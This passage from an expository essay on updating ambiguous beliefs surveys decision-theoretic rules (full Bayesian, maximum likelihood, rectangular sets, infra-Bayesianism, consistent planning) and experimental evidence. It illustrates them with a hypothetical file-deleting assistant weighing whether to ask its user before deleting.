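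Someone who does foresee the change would rather not hear the announcement. Committing to black beforehand is worth 2/3, but if they listen they will bet on red, which is worth 1/3 from the earlier standpoint. They would let up to 1/3 be subtracted from every payoff to avoid the news. When yellow pays 0, a person who uses maximum likelihood would also rather not listen, since committing to red is worth 1/3 and listening leads them to bet on black, which is worth 0 from the earlier standpoint. This aversion to information doesn't require dilation, because maximum likelihood turns the ambiguity about black into an exact probability of 2/3.

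The file-deleting assistant faces the same problem if it uses maximum likelihood. Suppose that, if the user leaves the folder alone, the assistant will ask. Before the evidence, the plan to ask in either case is worth 5, and the plan to delete everything if the folder goes is worth only 3.97. Once the folder has gone, however, the assistant deletes everything. If it foresaw this, it would give up as much as 1.03 to avoid seeing what the user does with the folder, although watching the user is how it learns what the user wants.

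Under full Bayesian updating the assistant asks, as planned. No payoff in the example is high enough to make deleting the better plan.

### Making the set rectangular

Epstein and Schneider (2002), in *Recursive Multiple-Priors*, keep both consequentialism and dynamic consistency by restricting the set of priors. Suppose the person will learn which of the events E₁, …, Eₙ has happened. Take the probabilities of these events from one prior m in the set, and the conditional probabilities given each event from any other priors p₁, …, pₙ in the set. The combination gives a state s in Eᵢ the probability

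m(Eᵢ) × pᵢ(s | Eᵢ).

A set of priors is rectangular if it contains every prior made by combining one member's probabilities for the possible evidence with any members' conditional probabilities after each piece of evidence. Epstein and Schneider assume maxmin preferences at every stage and the same attitude to known risks throughout. They prove that these preferences are consequentialist and dynamically consistent exactly when the set is rectangular and the person updates every prior by Bayes' rule.

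Rectangularity works because Nature, so to speak, can choose the worst probability of each piece of news separately from the worst odds after it. The value of a plan is then

V(f) = the minimum over m of the sum of m(Eᵢ) × V(f given Eᵢ),

where V(f given Eᵢ) is the value after updating every prior. A change that raises one of the later values and leaves the others alone can't lower the total, so what is better later is also at least as good now.

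In a rectangular set, full Bayesian and maximum-likelihood updating give the same result. If p is any prior in the set and q is one that gives the event E its highest probability, the set also contains a prior with q's probability for E and p's conditional probabilities given E. Maximum-likelihood updating keeps this prior, and Bayes' rule gives it the same posterior as p. Maximum-likelihood updating therefore produces every posterior that full Bayesian updating does. Rules between these two, such as Kovach's threshold, must also give this result.

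The set of priors for Ellsberg's urn isn't rectangular, because a single number λ determines both the probability of "not yellow" and the odds of red against black given "not yellow". Making the set rectangular requires adding priors that combine different values of λ. With λ = 0, "not yellow" has probability 1/3, and with λ = 2/3, red has probability 1/3 given "not yellow". Combining these gives red a probability of 1/3 × 1/3 = 1/9, which Al-Najjar and Weinstein use to show that the original set isn't rectangular. The opposite combination gives red probability 1.

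| Bet | Worst case, original set | Worst case, smallest rectangular set |
|---|---|---|
| Red | 1/3 | 1/9 |
| Black | 0 | 0 |
| Red or yellow | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Black or yellow | 2/3 | 0 |

The person now bets on red in both problems and never changes plan. But they no longer make the choices that the maxmin criterion was meant to explain, since they prefer "red or yellow" to "black or yellow". Their priors also no longer reflect the one fact they knew about the urn, that a third of the balls are red.

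Epstein and Schneider acknowledge this drawback, and use the urn to show that dynamic consistency is problematic in some settings. They distinguish the set of probability laws that a person thinks possible from the set that represents the person's preferences, which may be larger because it also reflects reasoning backwards from later choices. In many economic models the larger set is natural. In one of their examples, a quantity moves up or down by 1 in each period, and the person knows only that the chance of moving up lies in some interval around 1/2. If that chance can differ from one period to the next, any combination of chances from the interval is possible, so the set of possible laws is already rectangular.

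Whether a set is rectangular also depends on what the person will learn. If the announcement were "red" or "not red", the urn's original set would be rectangular, because every prior gives red the probability 1/3. Al-Najjar and Weinstein object that a theory of rational choice should cover how to respond to any information that arrives, not only the kinds that cause no trouble.

In the assistant's case, the enlargement conflicts with the human model, which fixes the odds of an unread deletion under h1 (all old files gone) at 4 to 1. Combining the highest probability of a deletion, 0.592, with the conditional probabilities from the corner with Q on h3 (archive kept) changes those odds to about 7 to 1. The designers would have to let the assistant use priors that contradict the human model, which they had treated as certain.

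*Partially Identified Ambiguity* (Lim, 2026) studies the same problem in statistics. It shows that when every prior gives the data the same probabilities, updating every prior and then taking the worst case amounts to planning with the enlarged rectangular set. That set can include beliefs about the unknown quantity that the researcher never held, although researchers often describe the procedure as simply more cautious than choosing a complete plan beforehand.

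In Lim's example, a policy had an average effect of either −2 or 2 in a study population, with equal probability. Its average effect in the target population differs from that by at most 1. The researcher also believes that the expected effect in the target population is zero, so if the average effect there is −3 in the bad case, it must be 3 in the good case. Approving the policy whatever the study shows therefore has an expected effect of 0. Now suppose the study reveals for certain which case holds, and the researcher takes the worst case after each result. The worst cases are −3 after a bad result and 1 after a good one, which average to −1, but no prior in the original set contains both figures. If the study is right only with probability p, the average is −(2p − 1), so a more accurate study makes the same decision look worse.

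Lim proves that the procedure adds no such beliefs exactly when two conditions hold. The ambiguity must concern only distinctions that the data could never reveal, and the researcher's uncertainty about each group of indistinguishable cases must be unconnected with the uncertainty about the others. Restricting the expected effect to zero violates the second condition because it connects the groups. Lim recommends updating every prior and then taking the worst case only when both conditions hold.

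### Choosing the priors to fit the plan

Hanany and Klibanoff leave the original set unchanged and give up consequentialism. They require that if a person chose an act g from a menu before the evidence, then after learning E the person still finds g at least as good as every other act on the menu with the same payoffs as g outside E. The last condition is needed because someone who has spread a budget over bets on several events would naturally wish, after learning E, that they had staked everything on E. That wish is not evidence of inconsistency, because staking everything on E would have paid less if E had not happened.

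Their rules apply Bayes' rule to only some of the priors, and the plan and the menu determine which. In the urn, suppose the person can also toss a coin to decide between red and black. If yellow pays 0, they planned to bet on red, and can keep every prior with λ up to 1/3. Each of these priors gives red a probability of at least 1/2 after "not yellow". If yellow pays 1, they planned to bet on black, and keep the priors with λ of 1/3 or more.

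Hanany and Klibanoff show that updating only the prior with λ = 1/3, which belongs to both sets, doesn't always work. They add a third option called "Hedge", which in Ellsberg's urn might pay 0.6 on either red or black and the same as the other bets on yellow. Hedge doesn't change the best plans, since it is worth 0.2 when yellow pays 0 and 0.6 when yellow pays 1. But after "not yellow" it pays 0.6 for certain, so the planned bet has to be worth at least 0.6. To stay with red, the person can keep only priors with λ of at most 2/9, and to stay with black, only those with λ of at least 1/2, so no single prior works for both plans.

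The assistant can keep all its priors when its plan is to ask, because asking has a payoff of 5 under every one of them. If leaving the folder alone had a payoff of 20, its best plan would have been to delete, and after the deletion it would have to drop the priors near the corner with Q on h3. Its weight on the hypothesis that the user wants the archive kept would then depend on a payoff it can no longer receive.

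Frequentist statisticians use similar plans. A minimax rule specifies an action for each possible data set, chosen to guard against the worst possible truth. Lim and Park (2026), in *Dynamically Consistent Statistical Decisions*, study what happens once the data are in, when the statistician may abandon the plan. A drug regulator, for instance, might reject a drug whose trial met its published conditions for approval. The statistician has no prior to update, so Lim and Park construct one from a game in which Nature picks a distribution over the possible truths to make the statistician do as badly as possible. At the game's equilibrium, the minimax rule is the best response to Nature's distribution, called the least favourable prior. If the statistician updates that prior by Bayes' rule, the minimax rule's action is still the best one, except perhaps for data that had zero probability under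 the prior.

When red and black are the only bets on the urn, the least favourable priors are those with λ ≤ 1/3 if yellow pays 0 and those with λ ≥ 1/3 if yellow pays 1. Hanany and Klibanoff keep the same priors. Lim and Park warn that a least favourable prior depends on the available options and the criterion, and need not match anyone's beliefs. They propose testing whether a researcher who has seen the data would find the updated least favourable prior unreasonable. If so, the minimax guarantee is little reason for the researcher to follow the rule now.

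### Carrying along what did not happen

Infra-Bayesianism, a theory of learning agents developed for research on AI alignment, also makes the update depend on the plan, but it drops no priors. Diffractor and Vanessa, in *Introduction To The Infra-Bayesianism Sequence*, explain the idea with a fair coin. An agent sees the coin and then says "heads" or "tails". It doesn't know which of two environments it is in:

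- COPY pays 1 if the agent names the side that came up, and 0 otherwise.
- REVERSE HEADS pays 0.5 if the coin lands tails, whatever the agent says. If it lands heads, saying "tails" pays 1 and saying "heads" pays 0.

Suppose the agent would say "tails" on tails, which raises its payoff in COPY and doesn't lower it in REVERSE HEADS. The coin lands heads. Heads had probability 1/2 in both environments, so full Bayesian and maximum-likelihood updating keep both environments. Each answer has payoff 1 in one environment and 0 in the other, so the agent is indifferent. Before the toss it was not indifferent, because the tails branch contributed 0.5 to its expected payoff in COPY and 0.25 in REVERSE HEADS. The full plans compare as follows.

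| Answer on heads | COPY | REVERSE HEADS | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| "heads" | 0.5 + 0.5 = 1 | 0.25 + 0 = 0.25 | 0.25 |
| "tails" | 0.5 + 0 = 0.5 | 0.25 + 0.5 = 0.75 | 0.5 |

The infra-Bayesian update therefore stores two things for each prior p. One is the set of probabilities that p gives to the states in E, without scaling them up to total 1. The other is a number b, the expected utility that the agent would have received under p if E had not happened. An act f is worth

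the minimum, over all these pairs, of [ the sum over s in E of p(s) × u(f(s)) + b ],

and a final rescaling, the same for every act, sets the value of a certain 0 to 0 and that of a certain 1 to 1. Before the rescaling, this is the value that the plan had before the evidence, so the agent never reverses it.

In the urn example, the infra-Bayesian update values red at 1/3 and black at 2/3 when yellow pays 1, as Dempster's rule and maximum likelihood do. When yellow pays 0, it values red at 1 and black at 0, as the geometric rule does. The update is in effect Gilboa and Schmeidler's f-Bayesian rule, with the agent's actual prospects as the fixed act. Some fixed acts lead to preferences that no set of priors represents, so infra-Bayesianism uses a wider class of beliefs, which include both the unscaled probabilities and the numbers b.

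The drawback is that belief no longer depends on the evidence alone. Two assistants with the same priors and the same human model, watching the same user, can update differently because they would have gained different amounts if the user had left the folder alone. The agent also has to know what it would have done in situations that did not arise, and what that would have been worth under each prior.

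### Planning around the change of mind

Siniscalchi argues in *Two out of three ain't bad* that a theorist can have any two of full freedom in representing attitudes to ambiguity, consequentialism, and dynamic consistency, but not all three. Epstein and Schneider restrict the first, and Hanany and Klibanoff give up the second. Siniscalchi prefers to give up dynamic consistency and let the person plan around the inconsistency. The person predicts what they will choose later and then picks the best plan they will actually carry out. The economist Robert Strotz introduced this approach, called consistent planning, in the 1950s for changing tastes.

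In the urn with yellow paying 1, a consistent planner who updates every prior knows that they will bet on red after "not yellow". If they can't avoid the announcement, they treat that bet as given. They never pay for an option they won't use, so they avoid the dominated choice. But they would still pay to avoid the announcement if they could.

Siniscalchi denies that this shows a dislike of information. Refusing the news also lets the person commit to a bet now, and they may refuse it for that reason. If they could bind themselves to a complete plan, news could never hurt, because they could choose a plan that ignores it.

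To separate the two effects, Siniscalchi changes the example. In terms of Ellsberg's urn, one ticket now pays 1 on red or yellow, and the other pays 1 only on black. Without the announcement, the best choice is the first ticket, worth 1/3. With the announcement and a binding plan, the person can take the first ticket after "yellow" and the second after "not yellow". This plan pays 1 on black or yellow, so it is worth 2/3. With the announcement but no binding plan, they will choose the first ticket even after "not yellow", when it pays only on red, and the value falls back to 1/3. The information adds 1/3, and the inability to commit removes all of it. In a richer example of Siniscalchi's, it removes only part of the gain.

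Lim and Park build statistical criteria for a planner of this kind. The statistician needs a single probability distribution over the possible data, but not over the unknown truth. Once the data arrive, they may value actions by any procedure, such as taking the worst case over a confidence region. A plan is worth the average of these later values. The action chosen for one data set affects only its own term in the average, so the best plan consists of the best action for each data set, and the statistician has no reason to depart from it. The assistant's designers could do this only by settling on one probability for the unread deletion, but the set of priors gives a range from 0.452 to 0.592.

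### Whether the conflict discredits the criterion

Al-Najjar and Weinstein think these difficulties count against the whole approach. They use Gilboa and Schmeidler's test of rationality, under which a choice is rational if the person doesn't regret it after someone explains the analysis to them. Ellsberg's choices seem to pass this test when considered alone, but Al-Najjar and Weinstein argue that people should be embarrassed by what those choices imply once information arrives, however they try to resolve the difficulties.

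Al-Najjar and Weinstein use a sunk cost to argue against Hanany and Klibanoff's rule. Suppose yellow pays nothing, but for a fee of 0.3, payable in advance, the person can make it pay 1. The person pays the fee, because "black or yellow" less the fee is worth about 0.37 and a plain bet on red is worth 0.33. If the ball isn't yellow, the person then bets on black. With a fee of 0.35, the person would not have paid, and would now bet on red. After "not yellow", the two situations differ only by a fee that is already spent, which economics students learn to ignore. They also say that the rule offers little guidance, because a person must work out the whole plan before knowing which priors to keep. With many possible observations, that can take far more work than updating on the one that occurs.

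Siniscalchi replies that the fee only determines which plan is best, and that dependence on the plan is what Hanany and Klibanoff propose. He has a separate objection to their approach. Suppose the urn holds at most 30 black balls, so that λ is at most 1/3. If yellow pays 0, the person plans to bet on red and keeps every prior. If yellow pays 1 and they plan to bet on black, they can keep only the prior with λ = 1/3, and no ambiguity remains. They have received the same information in both cases. Ellsberg described ambiguity as a quality of a person's information, and on that understanding it should not depend on what yellow would have paid. The objection applies equally to infra-Bayesian updating.

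Critics and defenders of consistent planning disagree about what reflection can change. Al-Najjar and Weinstein accept that a smoker may reasonably throw away cigarettes, because the craving is a physical fact. But they see a set of priors as a mental model, which people can revise when they find that it leads them to refuse free information. Siniscalchi answers that theorists should let people reconsider first and study only the preferences that remain. If someone still prefers black before the announcement and red after it, he takes the inconsistency as given and sees the objection as no more than the critics' own taste for consistency. This makes consistent planning hard to refute, but it also loses much of its force as advice, since it can't tell people who are still reconsidering whether to keep their set of priors.

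The assistant's designers are in that position, and they can compute the best plan in advance and have the assistant follow it, which a person facing the urn may not be able to do. This makes the assistant dynamically consistent without any updating rule, but the plan is only as good as the designers' list of possible observations and payoffs. Al-Najjar and Weinstein propose going back to a single prior, which removes the conflict entirely. It would also have the assistant delete everything after one unread deletion, based on a best guess that its designers did not trust.

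Both sides agree that it is irrational to end up with a dominated choice because one failed to foresee one's own reversal, but they disagree about why people make Ellsberg's choices. Al-Najjar and Weinstein attribute them to a habit that makes sense when an opponent can rig the odds, but that people wrongly carry into the laboratory. Siniscalchi doubts that so many subjects in so many countries make this mistake, and expects evidence about how people act when information arrives in stages to be more useful than further argument about what is rational.

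## What people do in experiments

In Ellsberg's urn, the full Bayesian and maximum-likelihood rules lead to opposite bets after the announcement "not yellow", so an experimenter can test them with a single question. In *An experimental study of updating ambiguous beliefs*, Cohen, Gilboa and colleagues (2000) asked that question to 106 economics undergraduates who had not studied decision theory. They used Ellsberg's urn with blue balls instead of black and a hypothetical prize of 1,000 francs.

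The students first made Ellsberg's two choices. The experimenters then told them that the ball had been drawn and was not yellow, and asked them to choose again between red and blue. Of the 70 students who had made the usual ambiguity-averse choices, 42 now bet on red, the choice under full Bayesian updating, and 17 bet on blue, the choice under maximum likelihood. The other 11 were indifferent or could not decide. Nine of those 11 had answered in writing and, unlike the students interviewed individually, could not ask for clarification.

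The result favours the full Bayesian rule, but someone who ignores the announcement and repeats their first answer would also choose red. So would someone who sticks to a plan, since yellow pays nothing in this bet. A bet on red also doesn't show that a person kept every prior. Someone who considers every possible number of blue balls will bet on red under any likelihood threshold ρ below 1/2, or under Cheng's shrinkage rule with any α below 1/4.

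### Keeping the plan

Dominiak, Dürsch and Lefort (2009), in *A Dynamic Ellsberg Urn Experiment*, separated some of these explanations by asking two questions after the announcement. They tested 90 people in Mannheim, nearly all students, who earned €14 on average. The urn held 10 balls of one colour and 20 of two others in an unknown proportion. In the colours of Cohen's urn, subjects made each of Ellsberg's two choices, then made them again supposing that the ball was not yellow.

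A consequentialist gives the same answer to the last two questions, while someone who keeps to the original plan bets on red where yellow would have paid nothing and on blue where yellow would have paid. Subjects also rated how strongly they liked each choice, and the experimenters dropped as indifferent six who gave a rating of zero. Of the remaining 84, 46 had made the ambiguity-averse choices at the start.

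| Bets after "not yellow" | What the pattern fits | Subjects (of 46) |
|---|---|---|
| Red both times | full Bayesian updating | 29 |
| Blue both times | maximum-likelihood updating | 6 |
| Red if yellow paid nothing, blue if it paid | keeping the plan, or ignoring the news | 6 |
| Blue if yellow paid nothing, red if it paid | none of these | 5 |

Dominiak and colleagues take this as support for theories that keep consequentialism and give up dynamic consistency. The result also shows that few subjects ignored the announcement, since anyone who did would have repeated both earlier choices. The six people in the third row would have counted as full Bayesians on Cohen's single question.

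Another 32 subjects made first choices that a single prior could explain, and 11 of them then violated consequentialism, dynamic consistency or both. The other 21 satisfied both. They could include people who update every prior in a rectangular set, because the experiment cannot distinguish such people from those with a single prior.

A detail of the procedure weakens the evidence against planning. The subjects answered every question before anyone drew a ball. Their instructions said that if the first ball drawn for either of the last two questions was yellow, the experimenters would keep drawing until another colour came up. Someone who took this literally faced a new bet that yellow could not affect. The best plan for that bet was to choose red both times, so choosing red was consistent with planning. Maximum likelihood also recommends red to this person. A ball of another colour was certain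 to come up eventually whatever the urn contained, so learning that the ball was not yellow gave no reason to discard any prior.

Georgalos (2021), in *Dynamic decision making under ambiguity*, also asked whether such violations are part of a conscious strategy. Georgalos rejects Bayesian updating for more than half of the subjects and sorts those who depart from expected utility into three types. Resolute people carry out their original plan. Naive people do not foresee that they will abandon it. Sophisticated people foresee this and plan around it, as Siniscalchi's consistent planners do. A single choice made after the evidence, as in Cohen's experiment, does not show whether someone foresaw abandoning their plan.

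### Messages that may be false

Shishkin and Ortoleva (2019), in *Ambiguous Information and Dilation*, tested whether people value bets as dilation predicts, using 91 Princeton undergraduates. In one question, an urn held 50 balls of each of two colours, and each subject chose a colour and stated how much a $20 bet on it was worth. In another, a computer drew the ball and displayed a message about its colour. The message was true or false depending on the colour of a chip drawn from a bag of 100 chips in two colours, and subjects were not told how many there were of each.

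Suppose a subject thinks the message is true with probability between 0.2 and 0.8. After either message, full Bayesian updating widens the probability of each colour from exactly 1/2 to the range 0.2 to 0.8. An ambiguity-averse person should value the bet less and pay to avoid the message. Someone who likes ambiguity, and judges bets by their best case, should value the bet more.

Shishkin and Ortoleva measured each subject's attitude to ambiguity by comparing how much they valued a bet on the 50/50 urn and a bet on an urn of unknown composition. After dropping two people whose answers made no sense, they had 35 ambiguity-averse subjects. The message did not change the value of the bet for 20 of these, lowered it for 11 and raised it for 4. The median ambiguity-averse subject valued the bet on the unknown urn $2.50 less than the bet on the 50/50 urn, but the most averse subjects were not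 reliably more likely to value the bet less after the message. Only 13 of the 35 were willing to give up money to avoid the message.

The 17 subjects who liked ambiguity reacted as the theory predicts. Ten valued the bet more after the message, and the median increase for the group was $1. A rule that returns a single probability of 1/2, such as Tang's, fits most ambiguity-averse subjects, and Tang designed it partly for that purpose. Such a rule does not explain why the ambiguity seekers reacted.

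Hanany and Klibanoff's rule fits both groups. Before the message arrives, an ambiguity-averse person's best plan is to bet on a colour regardless of the message, which wins with probability 1/2. An ambiguity seeker's best plan is to choose the colour based on the message. But this explanation requires many people to keep to their plans, and few of Dominiak's subjects did. Shishkin and Ortoleva suggest that people may instead first decide whether to process a message, and apply one of the standard rules only if they expect it to help. Subjects had to click on the colour the message named, so they had at least read it.

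Two other experiments studied ambiguous messages without testing dilation. *Reacting to ambiguous messages* (Kellner, Le Quement and Riener, 2022) used three messages, only one of which was informative. According to Shishkin and Ortoleva's account of an earlier draft, people's reactions were related to their attitude to ambiguity, and were similar when a lottery with known odds determined a message's reliability. In *Hard-to-Interpret Signals* (Epstein and Halevy, 2023), subjects bet on an ambiguous state after signals that were always informative, but to an unknown degree. Not knowing the degree made them depart further from Bayesian updating. As Shishkin and Ortoleva report them, neither result identifies one rule for updating a set of priors.

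### When the rules predict the same choice

The Princeton experiment cannot distinguish full Bayesian from maximum-likelihood updating. The urn was 50/50, so each message had probability 1/2 however reliable the source was, and maximum-likelihood updating discards no priors. Cheng shows that this is one of two ways an experiment with ambiguous messages can fail to distinguish the rules.

In Cheng's setting, a bet pays 1 in a good state and 0 in a bad one, and the person knows the prior probability of the good state. A message reports the state with one of two accuracies, but the person doesn't know which. Good news raises the probability of the good state more if the source is accurate, so a person who takes the worst case assumes low accuracy after good news and high accuracy after bad news. Under maximum likelihood, the person instead assumes the accuracy that made the message more probable,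 which is high if the message reports the state that was more likely at the start and low if it reports the other one.

The table shows the six cases for a source that is right with probability 0.5 or 0.9. The last column gives the value of the bet after a message from a source known to be right with probability 0.7, the average of the two.

| Prior probability of the good state | News | Full Bayesian | Maximum likelihood | Known accuracy of 0.7 |
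|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | good | 0.70 | 0.95 | 0.84 |
| 0.7 | bad | 0.21 | 0.70 | 0.50 |
| 0.5 | good | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.70 |
| 0.5 | bad | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.30 |
| 0.3 | good | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.50 |
| 0.3 | bad | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.16 |

With a prior of 1/2, the message has the same probability at either accuracy, as in the Princeton experiment. With a prior of 0.3, the two rules end up with different sets, but the accuracy that makes the message most likely also gives the bet its lowest value, so the worst case is the same. The rules can give different values only when the prior is above 1/2. For those priors, the shrinkage rule with α = 1/2 gives the values in the last column. A person who values the bet at less than that has an α below 1/2, and one who values it at more has an α above 1/2.

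In *Learning from Unknown Information Sources*, Liang (2025) found that subjects reacted less to uncertain sources than to sources of known medium accuracy, especially when the news was good. Cheng, using an earlier version of the data, points out that when the good state was more likely at the start, subjects valued the bet less after good news from an uncertain source than after good news from the known source, and more after bad news. Under the shrinkage rule, this pattern requires α to be below 1/2 for one message and above 1/2 for the other. Where α makes no difference, all but one of the comparisons matched the rule's predictions.

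Liang explains the results by proposing that people are both insensitive and averse to uncertainty about a message's accuracy, whether the news is good or bad. Insensitivity weakens their reaction to any message, and aversion lowers the value of the bet. Both effects therefore lower the value after good news, but they partly cancel after bad news. Liang also found this pattern in how stock prices react to earnings forecasts by analysts with no track record.

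A likelihood threshold that is the same for every message can also produce these reactions. In the example with a prior of 0.7, any ρ between 0.84 and 0.88 makes the bet's value lower than with the known source after good news and higher after bad news. Such a range exists whenever the good state is initially more likely and the average accuracy is above 1/2. The range is narrow, however, and in this example the threshold can lower the value after good news by at most 0.04.

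### Evidence that accumulates

In the urn experiments, people learn that something did not happen. Baillon, Bleichrodt and colleagues (2013), in *Learning under ambiguity*, instead studied evidence that builds up. They had 64 finance students at Erasmus University value options on newly listed stocks, given different amounts of information about the stocks' earlier returns. From these values they estimated each student's pessimism and insensitivity to differences in likelihood. When both measures lie in the usual range, the insensitivity measure also equals the weight of complete ignorance in a set of priors built around one probability model.

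More information reduced the students' insensitivity but did not change their pessimism. The drop in insensitivity counts against applying full Bayesian updating to a mixture that gives some weight to ignorance, since Zimper showed that under this rule the weight grows over a long record. The students came closer to expected utility as they learned, but still departed from it.

A much larger experiment tested how people use advice without being told how reliable it is. Kovach, Martin and Tserenjigmid (2026), in *Learning from an Unknown DGP*, showed photographs of faces to 377 US residents over 160 rounds. ("DGP" stands for data-generating process, here the way the advice is produced.) Participants gave the probability that the person was over 21, saw an AI system's recommendation of "over" or "under", and could then revise their answer. Half knew how accurate the AI was, and the others were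 given no information about its accuracy.

Across 60,252 pairs of answers, people hardly changed their beliefs when the AI's recommendation confirmed a belief close to 0 or 1. They changed them most when it contradicted such a belief, and less when they had started out unsure. Bayes' rule with a fixed accuracy instead implies a larger change for people who start out unsure than for those whose near-certain belief is contradicted. If the AI is right 70 per cent of the time, the recommendation "under" should lower a belief of 0.5 to 0.3, but a belief of 0.95 only to 0.89. Bayes' rule also cannot change a belief of exactly 0 or 1, but people who reported such beliefs did change them. Full Bayesian and maximum-likelihood updating share this limitation, because they apply Bayes' rule to every prior they keep.

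In the models that fit best, people move part of the way towards a belief that agrees with the recommendation. In one of these models, people whose belief already agrees do not move. Kovach and colleagues did not design the experiment to test sets of priors, and we can't tell from a single reported number whether someone's range of probabilities widened. The same patterns appeared among participants who knew the AI's accuracy, so ambiguity about the source probably isn't the main cause.

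### How many people each rule describes

In both urn experiments, about six in ten of the ambiguity-averse subjects made choices consistent with the full Bayesian rule. Maximum likelihood fits the choices of 24 per cent of Cohen's subjects and 13 per cent of Dominiak's. Cheng cites a 2021 experiment by Kathleen Ngangoué in which a sizeable minority updated ambiguous beliefs by maximum likelihood. Under either rule, the ambiguity-averse subjects in Princeton would have marked down their bets, but only 31 per cent did.

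The difference may come from the kind of evidence. An announcement that excludes yellow removes one of the outcomes of the original bet, so people can't keep that bet as it was. When a message may be false, people can disregard it and keep their bet on the 50/50 urn unchanged. Most people who dislike ambiguity seem to do this when they can, which neither rule allows for.

It is also hard to explain both the urn bets and the responses to Liang's messages with one degree of willingness to discard priors. If a person's range for the number of blue balls is centred on 30, a bet on red after "not yellow" requires an α below 1/4, however wide the range is. On Cheng's reading, the responses of Liang's subjects to bad news require an α above 1/2. The threshold rule has a similar difficulty, because a ρ of at least 0.84, as in the example above, leads to a bet on red only if the person already believed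 that the urn held roughly 25 to 35 blue balls.

The two experiments used different people, and averages can hide individuals who each use one fixed rule. But Cheng finds the same reversal between good and bad news within individual subjects in Liang's experiment. If people update sets of priors by shrinkage, the amount of shrinkage must therefore depend on the news. Cheng allows for this in a contingent version of the rule, with a separate α for each event, but acknowledges that it predicts much less, because someone's reaction to good news then gives no information about how they will react to bad news.

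## Which value hypotheses a cautious learner keeps after watching a person act

No single rule seems to describe how people update a set of priors, but the designers of the file-deleting assistant have to choose one for it. The rule they choose determines how much weight the assistant still gives each hypothesis about the user after watching the user act.

Discarding a prior does not necessarily eliminate a hypothesis, because each of the assistant's priors spreads its probability over h1 (all old files gone), h2 (only duplicates gone) and h3 (archive kept). A hypothesis is eliminated only when every remaining prior gives it probability zero after the update. This happens if the human model makes the observed action impossible under that hypothesis, or if the rule has discarded every prior that gave the hypothesis any weight.

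The table compares the rules on the designers' set of priors after one and two unread deletions. Asking is worth 5 throughout.

| Rule | Probability of h3 after one deletion | Value of deleting everything after one | Value after two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full Bayesian | 0.027 to 0.080 | 2.73 | 7.94 |
| Dempster-Shafer (Smets's encoding) | 0.030 to 0.059 | 3.67 | 8.14 |
| Best guess alone | 0.037 | 5.63 | 8.58 |
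| Maximum likelihood | 0.027 | 6.81 | 9.01 |

Every rule keeps h3 as a possibility. Maximum-likelihood updating discards all but one of the priors, but h3 still has a probability of 0.027 under the remaining one, down from 0.16. The rules recommend different actions because the stakes are high enough for small differences in probability to matter. Moving one percentage point of probability from h1 to h3 lowers the value of deleting by 0.7.

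After the second deletion, all the rules recommend deleting, including the full Bayesian one. The worst prior is now the corner with Q on h2, because each deletion divides the odds of h3 against h1 by eight, but the odds of h2 against h1 by only two.

Maximum-likelihood updating is sometimes no bolder than full Bayesian updating. If the user leaves the first folder alone, maximum likelihood keeps only the corner with Q on h3, which made that choice most probable. That corner is also the worst one for deleting, so both rules value deleting at −33.49.

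### Starting with no opinion

The results are very different if the designers have no best guess and give the assistant the vacuous set, which contains every distribution over the three hypotheses.

| Unread deletions | Full Bayesian | Dempster-Shafer (Smets) | Dempster-Shafer (consonant) | Maximum likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −60 | −60 | −60 | −60 |
| 1 | −60 | −1.08 | −1.75 | 10 |
| 2 | −60 | 7.19 | 7.03 | 10 |

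The full Bayesian value never moves, because of the prior that is certain of h3. This is belief inertia about what a person wants.

Maximum likelihood goes to the other extreme. It keeps only the prior that assigns probability 1 to h1, so it rules out both h2 and h3 after a single folder. Later evidence cannot bring them back unless the assistant retests its original priors.

The starting belief puts all its mass on the set of three hypotheses, so combining it with the evidence by Dempster's rule leaves only the masses from the human model. With Smets's encoding, the plausibility of h3 falls from 1 to 0.11 after one deletion and to 0.014 after two. The assistant therefore asks after the first deletion, and after the second it deletes everything.

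A small restriction on the vacuous set lets the full Bayesian assistant learn too. If every prior must give each hypothesis at least 0.05, the worst-case value of deleting rises above 5 after four unread deletions in a row. With a minimum of 0.01, it takes six deletions. The designers have to choose that minimum without evidence, and it determines how long the assistant waits.

### What each rule risks if the user wants the archive

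Suppose h3 is true. The user deletes a given folder unread with probability 0.1, perhaps out of haste. If this happens with the first folder, an assistant that starts with the designers' set and uses maximum likelihood will delete everything, and so will one that has only the best guess. With full Bayesian or Dempster-Shafer updating, the assistant waits for more evidence, and the chance that the user deletes both of the first two folders unread is 0.01.

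The risk grows if the assistant keeps watching and deletes everything as soon as deleting is worth more than asking. The chance that it ever destroys the archive is then about 1.6 per cent with the full Bayesian rule and 3 per cent with Smets's encoding. The chance is about 11 per cent if the assistant uses its best guess alone, or if it uses maximum likelihood and retests all its priors against the whole record.

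Caution does worse when h1 is true. Compared with always asking, the plan to delete everything after one unread deletion gains 4 under h1, but loses 1.2 under h2 and 6.5 under h3. The plan therefore does better on average only if h1 is a good deal more probable than h3. Its average gain is 0.34 under the best guess, but at the corner with Q on h3 it loses 1.03 on average.

### Hypotheses that behaviour cannot separate

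Some hypotheses predict the same behaviour. Suppose the user also has a backup drive, and h1 splits into h1a, under which the user wants the drive emptied too, and h1b, under which the user wants it kept. Under both, the user deletes an ordinary folder unread with probability 0.8, so watching the user handle ordinary folders does not change the odds between h1a and h1b under any prior.

An assistant that began with no opinion about those odds, and so allowed every possible value, therefore still allows every value after updating. Full Bayesian updating keeps them all because Bayes' rule does not change the odds. Maximum likelihood also keeps them all, since priors that differ only in how they divide h1 give the evidence the same probability. Dempster's rule with the consonant encoding leaves the mass for h1 on the pair, undivided. Under all three rules, the assistant remains as cautious about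 the drive as before, even after it has settled the question of the folders.

Smets's encoding is an exception. Both hypotheses survive, but the ignorance about them gradually shrinks, as it did when the assistant watched coin tosses. If the assistant is sure of h1, emptying the drive is worth 10 under h1a and −8 under h1b, and leaving it alone is worth 0, then the worst-case value of emptying the drive starts at −8. After eight unread deletions that value is above 0, so the assistant empties the drive, although nothing it saw had any bearing on the drive.

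Much of the research on learning what people want from their behaviour starts from the problem that different wants can explain the same behaviour. Researchers represent a person's wants by a reward function, which gives each situation or action a numerical score, and call inferring it from behaviour inverse reinforcement learning. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids*, point out that many reward functions remain possible even when we know exactly how an expert acts in every situation. This holds for all three models of the expert they consider: one who always acts optimally, one who trades reward against randomness, and one who chooses better actions with higher probability. Reward functions that fit the same behaviour in one environment can recommend different behaviour in another.

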